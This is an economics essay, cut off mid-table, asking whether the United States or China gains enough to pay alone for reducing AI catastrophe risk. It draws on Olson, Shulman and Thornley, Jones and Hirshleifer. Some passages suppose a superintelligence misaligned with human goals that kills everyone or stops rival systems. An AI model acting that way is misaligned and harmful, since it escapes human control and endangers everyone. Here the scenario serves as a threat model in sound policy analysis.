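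The first dollar spent produces $100 of benefit worldwide. A state with exactly 1 percent of the benefit, about Germany's share, gets back $1 from that dollar and less from every later one, so it has no reason to start spending. The United Kingdom would get back 84 cents, and would need a worldwide benefit of $120 per dollar to break even.

The state with 4.2 percent would spend much more than $32 billion if the only alternative were nothing. A $90 billion program would be worth about $97 billion to its people, so it would accept that program if it couldn't have a smaller one. It would break even at about $101 billion. A program designed for one country to fund might therefore raise more money if that country were offered a single large project instead of a choice of amount. I expect this to work only where the project is hard to divide, since a government can usually fund part of a research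 agenda.

Start-up costs have the opposite effect. Olson expected the first unit of most public goods to be unusually expensive, because a bridge or an organization is of little use until it is complete. At its preferred level of spending, the state with 4.2 percent gains $60 billion and pays $32 billion, for a net gain of $28 billion. If it also had to spend $40 billion on facilities before any research could begin, it would spend nothing. The state with 17.2 percent, with a net gain of $327 billion, would still go ahead.

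Olson (2008) later restated the result in terms of demand in *Collective Action*. The member with the highest demand for the good buys the amount it wants, and the others, who wanted less, get that amount for free and buy none. In the example, once the state with 17.2 percent has spent $162 billion, the state with 4.2 percent has no reason to add anything.

### Does it matter how many others benefit?

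Olson argued that larger groups are worse at providing public goods partly because each member gets a smaller fraction of the benefit. In *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988), the sociologists Oliver and Marwell objected that the fraction is irrelevant if the good has joint supply, meaning that it costs the same however many people benefit.

They give two examples from university computing. In the first, a department's terminals are open equally to all its members. Someone who buys a $500 terminal gets a tenth of its use in a department of 10 people, but only a hundredth in a department of 100. The purchase is worthwhile only if the buyer values full use of a terminal at more than $5,000 in the small department, or more than $50,000 in the large one. The number of other users matters here because they compete for the same terminals.

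The second example is a piece of software that Oliver and Marwell needed for their own research. The license covered the whole computer. They could have kept the program in a private file, but they made it available to everyone because other people's use cost them nothing. They bought it because it was worth the price to them, however many other people used it.

Most ways of reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe are like the software in that their cost does not depend on how many people benefit. A method for controlling an AI system, for example, costs the same to develop whether the system's failure would have killed one billion people or eight billion. The 96 percent of the benefit that goes to foreigners does not reduce the benefit to Americans, so it does not weaken the United States' reason to pay.

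Olson's rule is consistent with this. F is the country's benefit divided by the world's benefit, V, so F times V is the country's benefit. Olson said in a footnote that he could have made the same point from the member's own costs and benefits alone, and that he brought in the group's gain to study the effect of group size.

The share does affect how far the country's spending falls short of what is best for the world. Suppose other countries' populations grew until the world had 16.6 billion people, while the American population stayed at 349 million. The American share would fall from 4.2 to 2.1 percent, and the bar would rise from 24 to 48. But every reduction in risk would also be worth twice as much to the world, so the same programs would clear the bar as before. In the logarithmic example, the United States would still spend $32 billion, but the world's best level of spending would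 rise from $990 billion to $1,990 billion. The American contribution would fall from about 3 percent of that level to less than 2 percent.

So Oliver and Marwell are right about whether a country should act, and Olson is right that a larger group falls further short of its best level. Oliver and Marwell are a little unfair when they write that Olson never discussed how joint supply would affect his argument about size. In another footnote, Olson imagines a good so cheap that any one member of a small group would buy it, then supposes that millions of people join while the cost stays the same. He concedes that one member would still buy the good, but adds that the amount would be "incredibly suboptimal".

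Olson dismissed that case because he thought it hardly ever occurs. He assumed that the public goods large groups want are too expensive for anyone with a small fraction of the benefit to buy alone, and wrote that an exception might need a total benefit thousands or millions of times the cost. That seems reasonable for a lobby with thousands of similar members, but much less convincing for states, because a few of them are so large. For the United States to gain from paying alone, the total benefit needs to be only 24 times the cost.

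Chamberlin's *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size* (1974) had already corrected another part of Olson's argument, the conclusion that larger groups provide less of a public good in total. Olson distinguished inclusive goods, such as a law that helps everyone in an industry, from exclusive goods, such as a high price that firms maintain by restricting output. A newcomer takes sales from the other firms but doesn't reduce their benefit from the law. Chamberlin showed that the total provided falls with group size for exclusive goods but rises for inclusive ones. A lower risk of AI catastrophe is an inclusive good.

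Oliver and Marwell go further and argue that a larger group is more likely to include someone willing to pay. They imagine that one computer user in 100 has both the desire and the money to connect their institution to an international network. With 10 users, the chance that at least one will pay is about 10 percent. With 100 users it is about 60 percent, and with 1,000 it is nearly certain. This argument adds little for states, since everyone already knows which ones are large. But it supports their broader point that people usually fail to act because of the cost of the good and their own lack of resources, not because of the number of free riders.

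### Why the unit does not change the decision

Counting money instead of lives lowers the American bar from 24 to just under 4, if the income elasticity of VSL is 1. But V changes too, so the United States can't justify paying for many more programs simply by switching units.

Suppose a program reduces each person's risk of death by the same amount, r. One way to value it is to apply the American VSL to everyone on Earth:

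V = r × world population × American VSL

F = American population ÷ world population.

When we multiply F by V, the world population cancels, leaving r × American population × American VSL.

The other way is to value the people of each country at that country's own VSL. V is then r times the sum of population × VSL over all countries. F is American population × American VSL, divided by that sum. The sum cancels, so F × V is again r × American population × American VSL.

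For example, take the 0.1 pp cut in the risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone, and suppose it costs $1 trillion:

| | V | F | American benefit | Global ratio | American bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American VSL for everyone | $118 trillion | 4.2% | $5 trillion | 118 | 24 |
| Each country's own VSL | $19 trillion | 26% | $5 trillion | 19 | 3.8 |

The program passes the test by a factor of five in both cases. A government could also ignore the global benefit and count only American lives. The program would save an expected 349,000 of them at a cost of about $2.9 million each, a fifth of the American value of a statistical life (VSL).

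The result depends on valuing the payer's people at the payer's own VSL. With an elasticity of 1, the Chinese VSL is about $2.2 million, so the same program is worth about $3.1 trillion to China. Multiplying $118 trillion by China's 17 percent share of the world's population would give $20 trillion, which is what the program would be worth to China if its people were as rich as Americans.

Comparing China's bar of 6 and the American bar of 24 with the same global ratio is therefore misleading. China's bar of 6 applies when V values everyone at the Chinese VSL. If V values everyone at the American VSL, China's bar is about 38, and China needs a better program than the United States does. In the logarithmic example, China would then stop spending at about $17 billion instead of $162 billion, while the United States would still spend $32 billion. At an elasticity of 0.55, China would spend about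 $52 billion.

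## Whether the United States and China gain enough to pay alone

To apply Olson's rule, a government needs to know what a program costs and how much it lowers the risk. Shulman and Thornley estimate both for a ten-year package of measures against engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI. They count only American lives, so the United States gains by paying for the whole package if their benefit-cost ratio is above 1.

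### The American case for a $400 billion package

Most of the money would go to defenses against disease:

| | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Protective equipment, vaccines and laboratory safety, as in the 2023 federal budget request | $176.4 billion |
| A network that looks for new pathogens in rivers and wastewater | $122.4 billion |
| A larger staff for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
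| Measures against nuclear war | up to $10 billion |
| AI safety research and governance | up to $10 billion |
| Total | $319.6 billion |

Shulman and Thornley round the total up to $400 billion. They expect the package to cut the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 pp, and they define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. The calculation then runs as follows:

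1. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people, so such an event would kill at least five of every nine. A cut of 0.1 pp in the risk of the event therefore cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 pp.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 expected lives.
3. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
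4. The government pays the whole cost at the start and gets the whole benefit after ten years. At a discount rate of 7 percent a year, $1.27 trillion shrinks to $646 billion.
5. Dividing $646 billion by $400 billion gives a ratio of 1.6.

About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive. If the government counts only the benefit to them, that benefit is worth $517 billion, and the ratio of benefit to cost falls to 1.3.

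These inputs are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley's best guess is that the package would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points. With that figure, the department's main VSL for 2021 ($11.8 million) and a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefit is $8.05 trillion and the ratio is just over 20. The larger cut in risk contributes most to the increase, a factor of five, but has the least evidence behind it. The higher VSL contributes a factor of 1.7 and the lower discount rate a factor of 1.5.

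Valuing lives differently makes the package look less worthwhile. American health researchers often judge a treatment by its cost per year of healthy life. At a threshold of $100,000 per year, and with the other cautious inputs, the package is worth $412 billion, barely more than it costs. At the older threshold of $50,000, it is worth $206 billion, less than it costs. Shulman and Thornley consider the older threshold out of date because nobody has adjusted it for inflation or rising incomes since the mid-1990s.

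The ratio is also an average over measures that a government could buy separately. Suppose half of the spending produced 80 percent of the cut in risk. On the cautious inputs, that half would have a ratio of 2.6 and the other half 0.65, so a government seeking value for money would stop at $200 billion. On the less cautious inputs, even the weaker half would have a ratio of 8. The objection is therefore strong only if the true figures are close to the cautious ones.

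The package's success is also weak evidence about AI, because pandemic measures make up 94 percent of the cost and can pay for themselves. COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. Cutting the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, and the pandemic measures cost about $30 billion a year. This argument rests on a historical record, since pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. AI has no such record, and the $10 billion for AI must be evaluated separately.

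### What $10 billion on AI must achieve

The $10 billion would pay for research on making powerful AI systems do what people intend, for research on how neural networks work inside, and for work on rules and institutions. Shulman and Thornley don't say how much of the 0.1 pp would come from it. But one can work backwards and ask how large a cut in risk would make the money worth spending. On the cautious inputs, 0.1 pp is worth $646 billion to Americans, so the break-even cut is

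$10 billion ÷ $646 billion × 0.1 pp = 0.0015 pp.

That is about 1 chance in 65,000 of preventing the catastrophe, or 2,800 expected American lives. Counting only Americans alive today raises that chance to 0.0019 percentage points, or about 1 in 53,000.

For any country, the break-even cut is

cost × (1 + discount rate)^10 ÷ (5/9 × population × VSL).

The table applies this to five countries, using their 2026 populations. The cautious columns use a discount rate of 7 percent and start from the $7 million American VSL. The other columns use 3 percent and start from the current American VSL of $14.2 million. For China, India and Tuvalu, the table scales the American value by income per person, assuming about $6,500 a year in Tuvalu. For the United Kingdom, the cautious columns use the British transport department's 2015 value of $2.3 million, and the others use the American value scaled by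 income.

| | VSL, cautious | Break-even cut, cautious | VSL, less cautious | Break-even cut, less cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $7 million | 0.0014 pp | $14.2 million | 0.0005 pp |
| China | $1.1 million | 0.0023 pp | $2.2 million | 0.0008 pp |
| India | $220,000 | 0.011 pp | $450,000 | 0.0036 pp |
| United Kingdom | $2.3 million | 0.022 pp | $9 million | 0.0038 pp |
| Tuvalu | $500,000 | impossible | $1 million | impossible |

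The United States and China need similar cuts in risk to justify paying $10 billion alone. China's is larger here, but if the value of a statistical life (VSL) rises less steeply with income (an elasticity of 0.55), China's figure on the less cautious inputs falls to 0.0003 percentage points, below the American one. India has more people than China but needs a cut almost five times as large because its income per person is lower. Tuvalu could never gain by paying $10 billion, because preventing even an otherwise certain catastrophe would be worth only $1.4 billion to its people on the cautious inputs, or $4.1 billion on the less cautious ones.

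The $400 billion package is much harder for other countries to justify. With the cautious inputs, its national ratio is 1.1 for China, 0.23 for India and 0.11 for the United Kingdom. A British government that considered only this calculation would reject it.

Nobody has measured how much $10 billion of AI safety work lowers the risk, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Shulman and Thornley call their 0.1 percentage point reduction a low bar, and the bar for AI alone is 65 times lower. I am more confident that a decade of well-run research would clear that lower bar than I am in any specific estimate of its effect.

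A program could also raise the risk, since some safety research makes AI systems more capable and may bring dangerous ones sooner. Suppose a program has a 60 percent chance of lowering the risk by 0.01 pp and a 40 percent chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected cut is only 0.002 pp. On the cautious inputs, this is still enough to justify paying alone for the United States, but not for China. Doubt about whether a program lowers the risk at all can therefore weaken the case for paying alone more than doubt about how much it lowers the risk.

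### How large the risk might be

Toby Ord estimates a 10 percent risk of disaster from AI over a century, based on a 50 percent chance that human-level AI arrives and a 20 percent chance of disaster if it does. If that risk is spread evenly, it is about 1 percent per decade. The United States would then break even if spending $10 billion removed one part in 700 of the risk.

Other estimates vary widely. Shulman and Thornley cite the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at more than 10 percent. A larger survey followed the 2022 survey of machine learning researchers. The economist Charles Jones reports in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) that its median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question, and that the averages were above 10 percent.

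Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, collected prominent individuals' estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe. The AI researcher Yann LeCun is confident that the risk is zero. Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano say about 50 percent, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy say almost 100 percent. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given figures of about 10 to 25 percent. In February 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 9 percent on average, with AI accounting for about 8 percentage points. Growiec and Prettner repeat a warning that such forecasts are probably too optimistic, because forecasters who predict survival face no penalty if everyone dies.

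The surveys have their own problems. Lashkari's slides, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (dated 2023, though they respond to Jones's 2025 paper), list several ways people misjudge small probabilities, such as being swayed by how a question is framed. Lashkari also quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main association of AI researchers, who complained that many of the questions came from the perspective of people already worried about extinction. Surveying 2,778 people does not correct that kind of bias.

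For the United States, though, most of this disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If someone puts the risk at 5 percent by 2100, or about 0.7 percent per decade, the $10 billion is worth spending as long as it removes at least 1/450 of the risk. For a skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1 percent by 2100, it would have to remove about a ninth, which is a lot to expect. Below about 0.01 percent by 2100, even eliminating the risk would not justify the spending. Someone who agrees with LeCun should therefore reject the spending, but people who agree with Hinton or with the median survey answer can support it.

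Some of these estimates include permanent disempowerment, which need not kill anyone, but the calculation counts only deaths. If half of the estimated probability were for outcomes that people survived, the program would need to remove twice as large a fraction of the total.

### Can an official defend such a small number?

A cut of 0.0015 percentage points reduces an individual American's risk of death by about 1 in 120,000. That is about a twelfth of the reduction that studies of the value of a statistical life (VSL) usually price. Safety agencies often deal with risks this small because they add up across a large population.

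Governments also spend money on unlikely catastrophes. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier 2025) cites a NASA planning document that gives the chance of an asteroid impact that might end civilization as about 1 in 700,000 per year. The United States still spent up to $2 billion on planetary defense between 2015 and 2024. The evidence is weaker for AI. Astronomers can count asteroids and calculate their orbits, and in 2022 NASA tested its method by changing the path of a harmless one. An official who claimed that a research grant would cut AI risk by 0.0015 percentage points could not point to similar evidence.

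An official can avoid claiming a precise effect by reporting the break-even figure and asking whether the program is likely to do better. The answer is still a judgment, but it is easier to examine. An unbiased guess is as likely to be too low as too high, so uncertainty alone is no reason to treat the benefit as zero. The main danger is bias, because the people who know most about a research program often want it funded.

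Lashkari suggests that governments may also dislike ambiguity, meaning they would plan for the worst of the probabilities they consider plausible. This makes them spend more if they know that research works but don't know how large the risk is, but it can make them spend nothing if they doubt that research works.

Chevalier raises a further doubt, about the VSL. She estimates that American asteroid spending halved a small risk to the whole population, at about $750,000 per expected American life saved. She treats this as the value the government implicitly put on a life, which would raise the break-even cut for AI on the cautious inputs to about 0.014 pp. Her figure is probably too low, because she counts an asteroid that could destroy a city as if it would kill everyone in the country. Leaving out those smaller asteroids gives about $1.2 million. Either way, the government spent far less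 than its own VSL would support, which suggests that it may not follow the rule for AI either.

### Jones's model

Jones asks what fraction of national income a country should spend on reducing AI risk. He begins with COVID-19, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP to limit a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3 percent of them. He then considers a 1 percent risk of death from AI. At a value of statistical life of $10 million, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid that risk, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

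But no one is offering to remove the whole risk, so the model also needs an assumption about how well spending works. A typical person divides their income between consumption now and reducing a single risk of extinction, which arrives at the end of a period of about ten years. If s is the fraction of income that goes to safety, the best choice satisfies

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × L,

where η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, δ is the remaining risk, and L is the value of the person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Jones suggests 0.01, 1 percent and 180 as low values. Multiplying them gives 0.018, so a country should spend about 1.8 percent of its income.

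The full model replaces the fixed η with a curve:

risk = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αx).

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending can remove, x is spending and α is its effectiveness. In the baseline case, the risk is 1 percent and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP achieves half of that reduction, lowering the risk to 0.75 percent. The baseline also excludes any concern for other people or future generations.

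| | Best spending, percent of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5 percent instead of 1 percent | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2 percent | 23.2 |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3 |
| Risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2 |

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs, such as a risk between 0 and 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones now puts the minimum at 1 percent of American GDP, more than $310 billion a year, and quotes him as saying "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now."

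These results look too high for the model's own assumptions. In the baseline case, spending a full year's GDP costs about $86,000 per person and cuts each person's risk of death by 0.25 percentage points. If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, that cut is worth $25,000, less than a third of its cost. Yet optimal spending in the model is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, or 1.58 years' GDP in total. Jones calculates that eliminating all the removable risk would be worth only 0.6 years' GDP.

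The likely cause is a mismatch of units. The model values a life in years of consumption but counts the sacrifice as if it lasted one year, although people pay for ten. Counting all ten years reduces the best level of spending in the baseline case to zero. When inputs are drawn at random from the same ranges, it also lowers the share of cases in which some spending is worthwhile from 67 percent to roughly 15. The short formula has the same problem, because its 1.8 percent is the total for the decade, or about 0.18 percent a year.

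Some government spending may still be justified. The model's curve makes the first $10 billion hardly more effective per dollar than the next trillion, but the first projects in a field that has received little money should do far more than that. At the baseline rate, $10 billion would cut the risk by about 0.0001 percentage points. Under Shulman and Thornley's cautious inputs, that is one fifteenth of the reduction the United States needs to justify the spending. The two calculations reach different conclusions about AI mainly because their assumed returns on spending differ so much.

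We can also check Jones's recommendation without the curve. Spending 1 percent of American GDP for ten years would cost about $3.1 trillion. If we value a statistical life at $10 million and don't discount, Americans gain if the spending cuts the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone by at least 0.09 percentage points. That is 9 percent of a 1 percent risk, or about 2 percent of a 5 percent risk. A cut that large is possible but far from certain. In slides from August 2025, Jones calls a smaller sum, $100 billion or a third of 1 percent of GDP, straightforward to justify. Under the same assumptions, spending that sum once would need to cut the risk by only 0.003 percentage points, and I think this figure is easier to defend.

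### Does the model describe one payer or many?

Chevalier points out that Jones never says who would pay. Every person in Jones's model spends the same amount, and the risk depends on total spending. The model's population could be that of the United States, whose consumption and value of a statistical life Jones uses, or that of the whole world.

If the people in the model are Americans, the model describes one country paying alone. Its result is directly comparable with Shulman and Thornley's, provided that "a year's GDP" means American GDP.

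If every country spent 1 percent of its GDP, the total would be about $1.17 trillion a year, of which Americans would pay $310 billion. The United States would have to spend 3.8 percent of its GDP to buy the same cut in risk by itself. A level of spending that is worthwhile for Americans when every country contributes can therefore be too expensive for them to fund alone. Shulman and Thornley make a similar point with a $1 trillion program that would be worth funding only for a coalition.

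The comparison with COVID-19 doesn't settle which reading is right. Chevalier notes that people who stayed at home mostly protected themselves, and that a government could give its own citizens the first vaccines. Neither is true of research that prevents human extinction. Americans' sacrifices during the pandemic may therefore be a poor guide to how much they would pay for a benefit that everyone else gets for free.

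Growiec and Prettner model a planner who acts for all humankind and chooses between a world with AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task and a world without it. The AI brings very fast growth if its goals match human welfare, and may kill everyone if they don't. If consumption would otherwise grow by 30 percent a year, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of the world's consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. With growth of 5 percent, the figure is still 71 percent.

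Those figures come from the less risk-averse version of the planner. With a more realistic aversion to risk, the planner rejects the technology unless the chance of immediate extinction is below about 1 in 100,000. In both versions, extinction is extremely bad compared with almost any loss of income, but neither version includes the cost of safety. The planner compares a risky world with one that is certain to be safe, and no government can buy that certainty. The paper calculates an American contribution by assuming that all countries share the cost in proportion to their consumption. The 87.5 percent figure therefore can't show that the United States should pay alone, or even that a particular research program is worth its cost.

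Growiec and Prettner (2025) also argue, in *The Paradox of Doom*, that people might pay less as the danger grows. A higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient, because they are less likely to be alive to enjoy what they save. Over ten years, the effect is modest. A 10 percent chance of extinction that the program did not reduce would lower the program's benefit at the end of the decade by about 10 percent, while a 7 percent discount rate already cuts it in half.

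### If the spending works ten or a hundred times less well

Suppose the $10 billion for AI cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. This is a fifth of Shulman and Thornley's best guess for their whole package, although AI accounts for more than half of the risk in the estimates they combine. The table gives the national benefit-cost ratio for this reduction and for reductions 10 and 100 times smaller. The first number in each cell uses the cautious inputs and the second uses the less cautious ones.

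| | Cut of 0.1 pp | Cut of 0.01 pp | Cut of 0.001 pp |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 69 to 205 | 6.9 to 20 | 0.7 to 2.0 |
| China | 44 to 129 | 4.4 to 13 | 0.4 to 1.3 |
| India | 9 to 27 | 0.9 to 2.7 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| United Kingdom | 5 to 26 | 0.5 to 2.6 | 0.05 to 0.3 |

If the spending is ten times less effective than this, the United States and China would each gain from paying the full cost alone, even with the cautious inputs, while India and the United Kingdom would gain only with the less cautious ones. If it is a hundred times less effective, India and the United Kingdom should not pay alone, and whether the United States and China should depends on the value of a statistical life (VSL) and the discount rate.

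Larger programs have much less room for error. A tenfold cut in effectiveness reduces the American ratio for the $400 billion package from 1.6 to 0.16 on the cautious inputs, and from 20 to 2 on the others. A hundredfold cut brings it below 1 on both. Jones finds that a fivefold cut in effectiveness is enough to reduce optimal spending to zero in his baseline case, even before any correction for units. If the VSL were a tenth as high, his proposal to spend 1 percent of GDP for ten years would need to cut the risk by 0.9 percentage points. That is nearly all of the 1 percent risk he assumes, and more than he thinks money could remove.

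The case for either country paying alone is therefore strong for about $10 billion over a decade and uncertain for hundreds of billions. Between those amounts, it depends on how quickly returns diminish. If $100 billion reduced risk only three times as much as $10 billion, the extra $90 billion would have a ratio about a fifth as high as the first $10 billion. In the middle column of the table, that is 1.5 to 4.6 for the United States and 1.0 to 2.9 for China, so the larger sum would still be worth it for the United States and would roughly break even for China on the cautious inputs.

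## Which parts of AI safety one country can supply by itself

The benefit-cost ratios for the United States and China assume that their spending lowers the risk. One country's spending may be enough to do that if it funds research that any developer can read and use. But a government can't make foreign companies careful by spending more at home.

### How the efforts of several countries combine

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the efforts of three countries, and X the amount of the good that all three enjoy:

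- Summation: X = x₁ + x₂ + x₃. Cuts in carbon emissions work this way, since a tonne counts the same wherever it comes from.
- Best-shot: X = the largest of x₁, x₂ and x₃. This fits a search for a single prize, such as a cure, where only the best attempt matters.
- Weakest-link: X = the smallest of x₁, x₂ and x₃. Each country looks after one link of a chain, and the chain is only as strong as its weakest link.

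Many goods fall between these types. In a correction to the paper, Hirshleifer (1985) ranked the efforts from smallest to largest and gave each a weight:

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃.

If every weight is 1, this is summation, and if the smallest effort has a weight of 1 and the others have 0, it is weakest-link. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes 2007) uses "weaker link" for goods in between, where small efforts count for more but large ones still count.

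Suppose country A makes an effort of 10, B 4 and C 1. The table shows how much of the good is supplied before and after one of them adds 5. The weaker-link column uses weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.2.

| | Best-shot | Summation | Weaker-link | Weakest-link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efforts of 10, 4 and 1 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| A adds 5 | 15 | 20 | 6 | 1 |
| B adds 5 | 10 | 20 | 7.5 | 1 |
| C adds 5 | 10 | 20 | 9 | 4 |

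A already does the most, and its extra effort adds 5 units to a best-shot or summation good but nothing to a weakest-link good. To raise the weakest-link good, A has to persuade C to do more, perhaps by paying for the extra work. The first 3 extra units in C raise the level from 1 to 4. To raise it further, B has to do more as well.

One country can supply a best-shot good by itself, but Hirshleifer concluded that voluntary supply falls furthest short of the best level for these goods, less far for summation goods, and least far for weakest-link goods. With a best-shot good, everything except the largest effort is wasted, so countries can't each add a little. One country supplies the good, and it considers only its own benefit. With a weakest-link good, a country that does less also lowers the level for itself, so it can't free ride. Countries will match each other up to the level that the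 least willing of them wants, which works well only if they want similar levels. If C thinks the danger is imaginary, A and B are limited to C's level.

### Sorting the parts of AI safety

The research project AI Impacts (2016) applied the economist Scott Barrett's five types of global public good to AI. Three match Hirshleifer's, though Barrett calls best-shot goods "single best efforts" and summation goods "aggregate efforts". The other two are mutual restraint, where countries must all refrain from something, such as testing nuclear weapons, and coordination, where they must all do the same thing, such as measuring time by one standard. The last column below gives a plausible AI safety example of each type.

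| Type | Supply depends on | Example from AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Best-shot | The largest effort | A breakthrough in controlling AI systems |
| Summation | The total effort | Many smaller research results and tests |
| Weakest-link | The smallest effort | Careful deployment by every capable developer |
| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Not building systems that nobody can control |
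| Coordination | Countries doing the same thing | A common format for reporting accidents |

Money can buy research, so Olson's rule applies to it directly. If safety requires solving many separate problems, as in Cotton-Barratt's model, research is a summation good, and each country's results add to the total. If everything depends on one discovery, research is a best-shot good, and only the best effort counts. A large country can supply either kind alone, but secrecy is more wasteful in the best-shot case because two countries may pay for the same discovery.

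In Barrett's scheme, mutual restraint needs no financing, but agreements on it are hard to enforce. A country can choose not to build an AI system and give up whatever it would have gained, but this doesn't stop anyone else from building one.

In a 2025 report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and its partners, Blomquist and colleagues also divide AI safety among these types. Their best-shot examples are robustness techniques and formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification. They class basic safety capabilities and monitoring as weakest-link goods, because unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone. Standards for assessing AI systems are an aggregate effort in their view, because developers may move to countries with lighter rules if only some countries take part.

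One country can pay to develop an assessment method, such as a test that detects deception in an AI system, and publish it for everyone. But an assessment standard that requires developers to run the test before releasing a system works only where a government enforces it.

A government also can't publish every test. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives the example of tests for whether a model can help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. These tests involve information that matters to national security and could leak to a rival. Blomquist and colleagues say reliability improvements and much alignment research (work on making systems pursue the goals people intend) are also hard to share, because they advance capabilities. They think monitoring tools, testing protocols, shutdown mechanisms and accident-response procedures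 are easier for governments to separate from advances in capability.

### Does the least careful developer decide the outcome?

AI Impacts treats the technical problem of making AI safe as a single best effort, at least when considered in isolation. Often at least one country would gain by solving it alone, so AI Impacts expects that governments would seriously try if they were not racing each other. The harder part, in its view, is for each government to refrain from sacrificing safety for speed and from using a very powerful AI system to benefit its own people or its leaders' allies.

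This analysis assumes that governments lead the development of AI. Companies lead it today, so a government has to influence most developers through regulation, purchasing or control of the chips they need.

The opposing view treats AI risk as a weakest-link problem, in which the developer that cares least about safety endangers everyone. One badly designed superintelligence might be enough to cause a catastrophe, and it might also prevent anyone from building a safer rival. Years of good research elsewhere could then make no difference. On this view, international agreements deserve at least as much attention as technical research.

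But if the first superintelligence can stop all its rivals, the outcome depends on the developer that builds it, which may not be the least careful one. A careful developer that was far enough ahead could protect everyone. The least careful developer decides the outcome if it builds superintelligence first, or if many developers can build dangerous systems and no earlier system stops them. Countries without a capable developer, such as Tuvalu, have no developer whose carelessness could decide the outcome.

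The pure weakest-link formula is also too strict for probabilities. Suppose three developers independently create risks of 0.1, 0.4 and 1 percent, for a total risk of just under 1.5 percent. If the most careful developer eliminated its part, the total would fall to about 1.4 percent, but it can't fall below 1 percent until the least careful developer changes. Safety is therefore closer to a weaker-link good, and a country can always remove some of the risk that comes from its own developers, unless the work moves abroad.

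The weakest link may also be a domestic company. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded the safety practices of nine AI companies on a scale from 0 to 4.3. Anthropic scored highest, at 2.66, and Europe's Mistral lowest, at 0.33. If all five American companies matched Anthropic, the lowest score would still be 0.33. But if Mistral and China's DeepSeek, at 0.47, are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the lowest score that matters is 0.65, for the American company xAI. The United States could then raise the minimum to as much as 0.87, the score of China's Alibaba Cloud, by regulating xAI alone. The grades are only a rough guide to catastrophic risk, since they also cover matters such as privacy and watermarks.

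AI Impacts and its opponents can therefore both be right about different parts of the problem. One country can supply much of the knowledge, but it can ensure careful use only among the developers it governs.

### How much of the risk a country controls

Let V be the value to the world of removing the whole risk of an AI catastrophe, and let c be the fraction of that risk that a state can remove. Then

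national gain = F × V × c.

Until now, V was the value of a particular cut in risk, so the calculation treated c as given. Writing c separately matters most for a country like India, which has a large F but few ways to influence the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

Most frontier development takes place in two countries. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, developers released 95 notable AI models in 2025. American institutions had a part in 50 of them, Chinese institutions in 30 and South Korean ones in 5. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each, and India does not appear in the chart.

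Computing capacity is even more concentrated. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, last updated in November 2026, estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China. A government can also regulate its companies' data centers abroad, and Epoch AI found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's capacity at the end of 2025.

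India's public AI program offers more than 38,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run AI models. *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026) reports that many of these GPUs are better suited to running models than to training frontier ones, and that many Indian startups adapt existing models instead of building their own. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, a powerful Nvidia chip. Even if every GPU in India's public program were as powerful as an H100, the program would have only about 0.2 percent of that capacity.

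India is expanding its computing capacity quickly. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) reports a target of 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2026. But world capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. If that growth continued through 2026, India's 100,000 GPUs would still be about 0.2 percent of world capacity.

For a rough comparison, suppose a catastrophe that would kill everyone has a 1 percent chance of happening over a decade. Suppose also that each country's developers create risk in proportion to the computing capacity in that country, and that good regulation would remove a fifth of the risk they create. The values below use an income elasticity of 1 and no discounting.

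| | Citizens' expected deaths from the whole risk | Risk arising at home | c | Own citizens saved | Value to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
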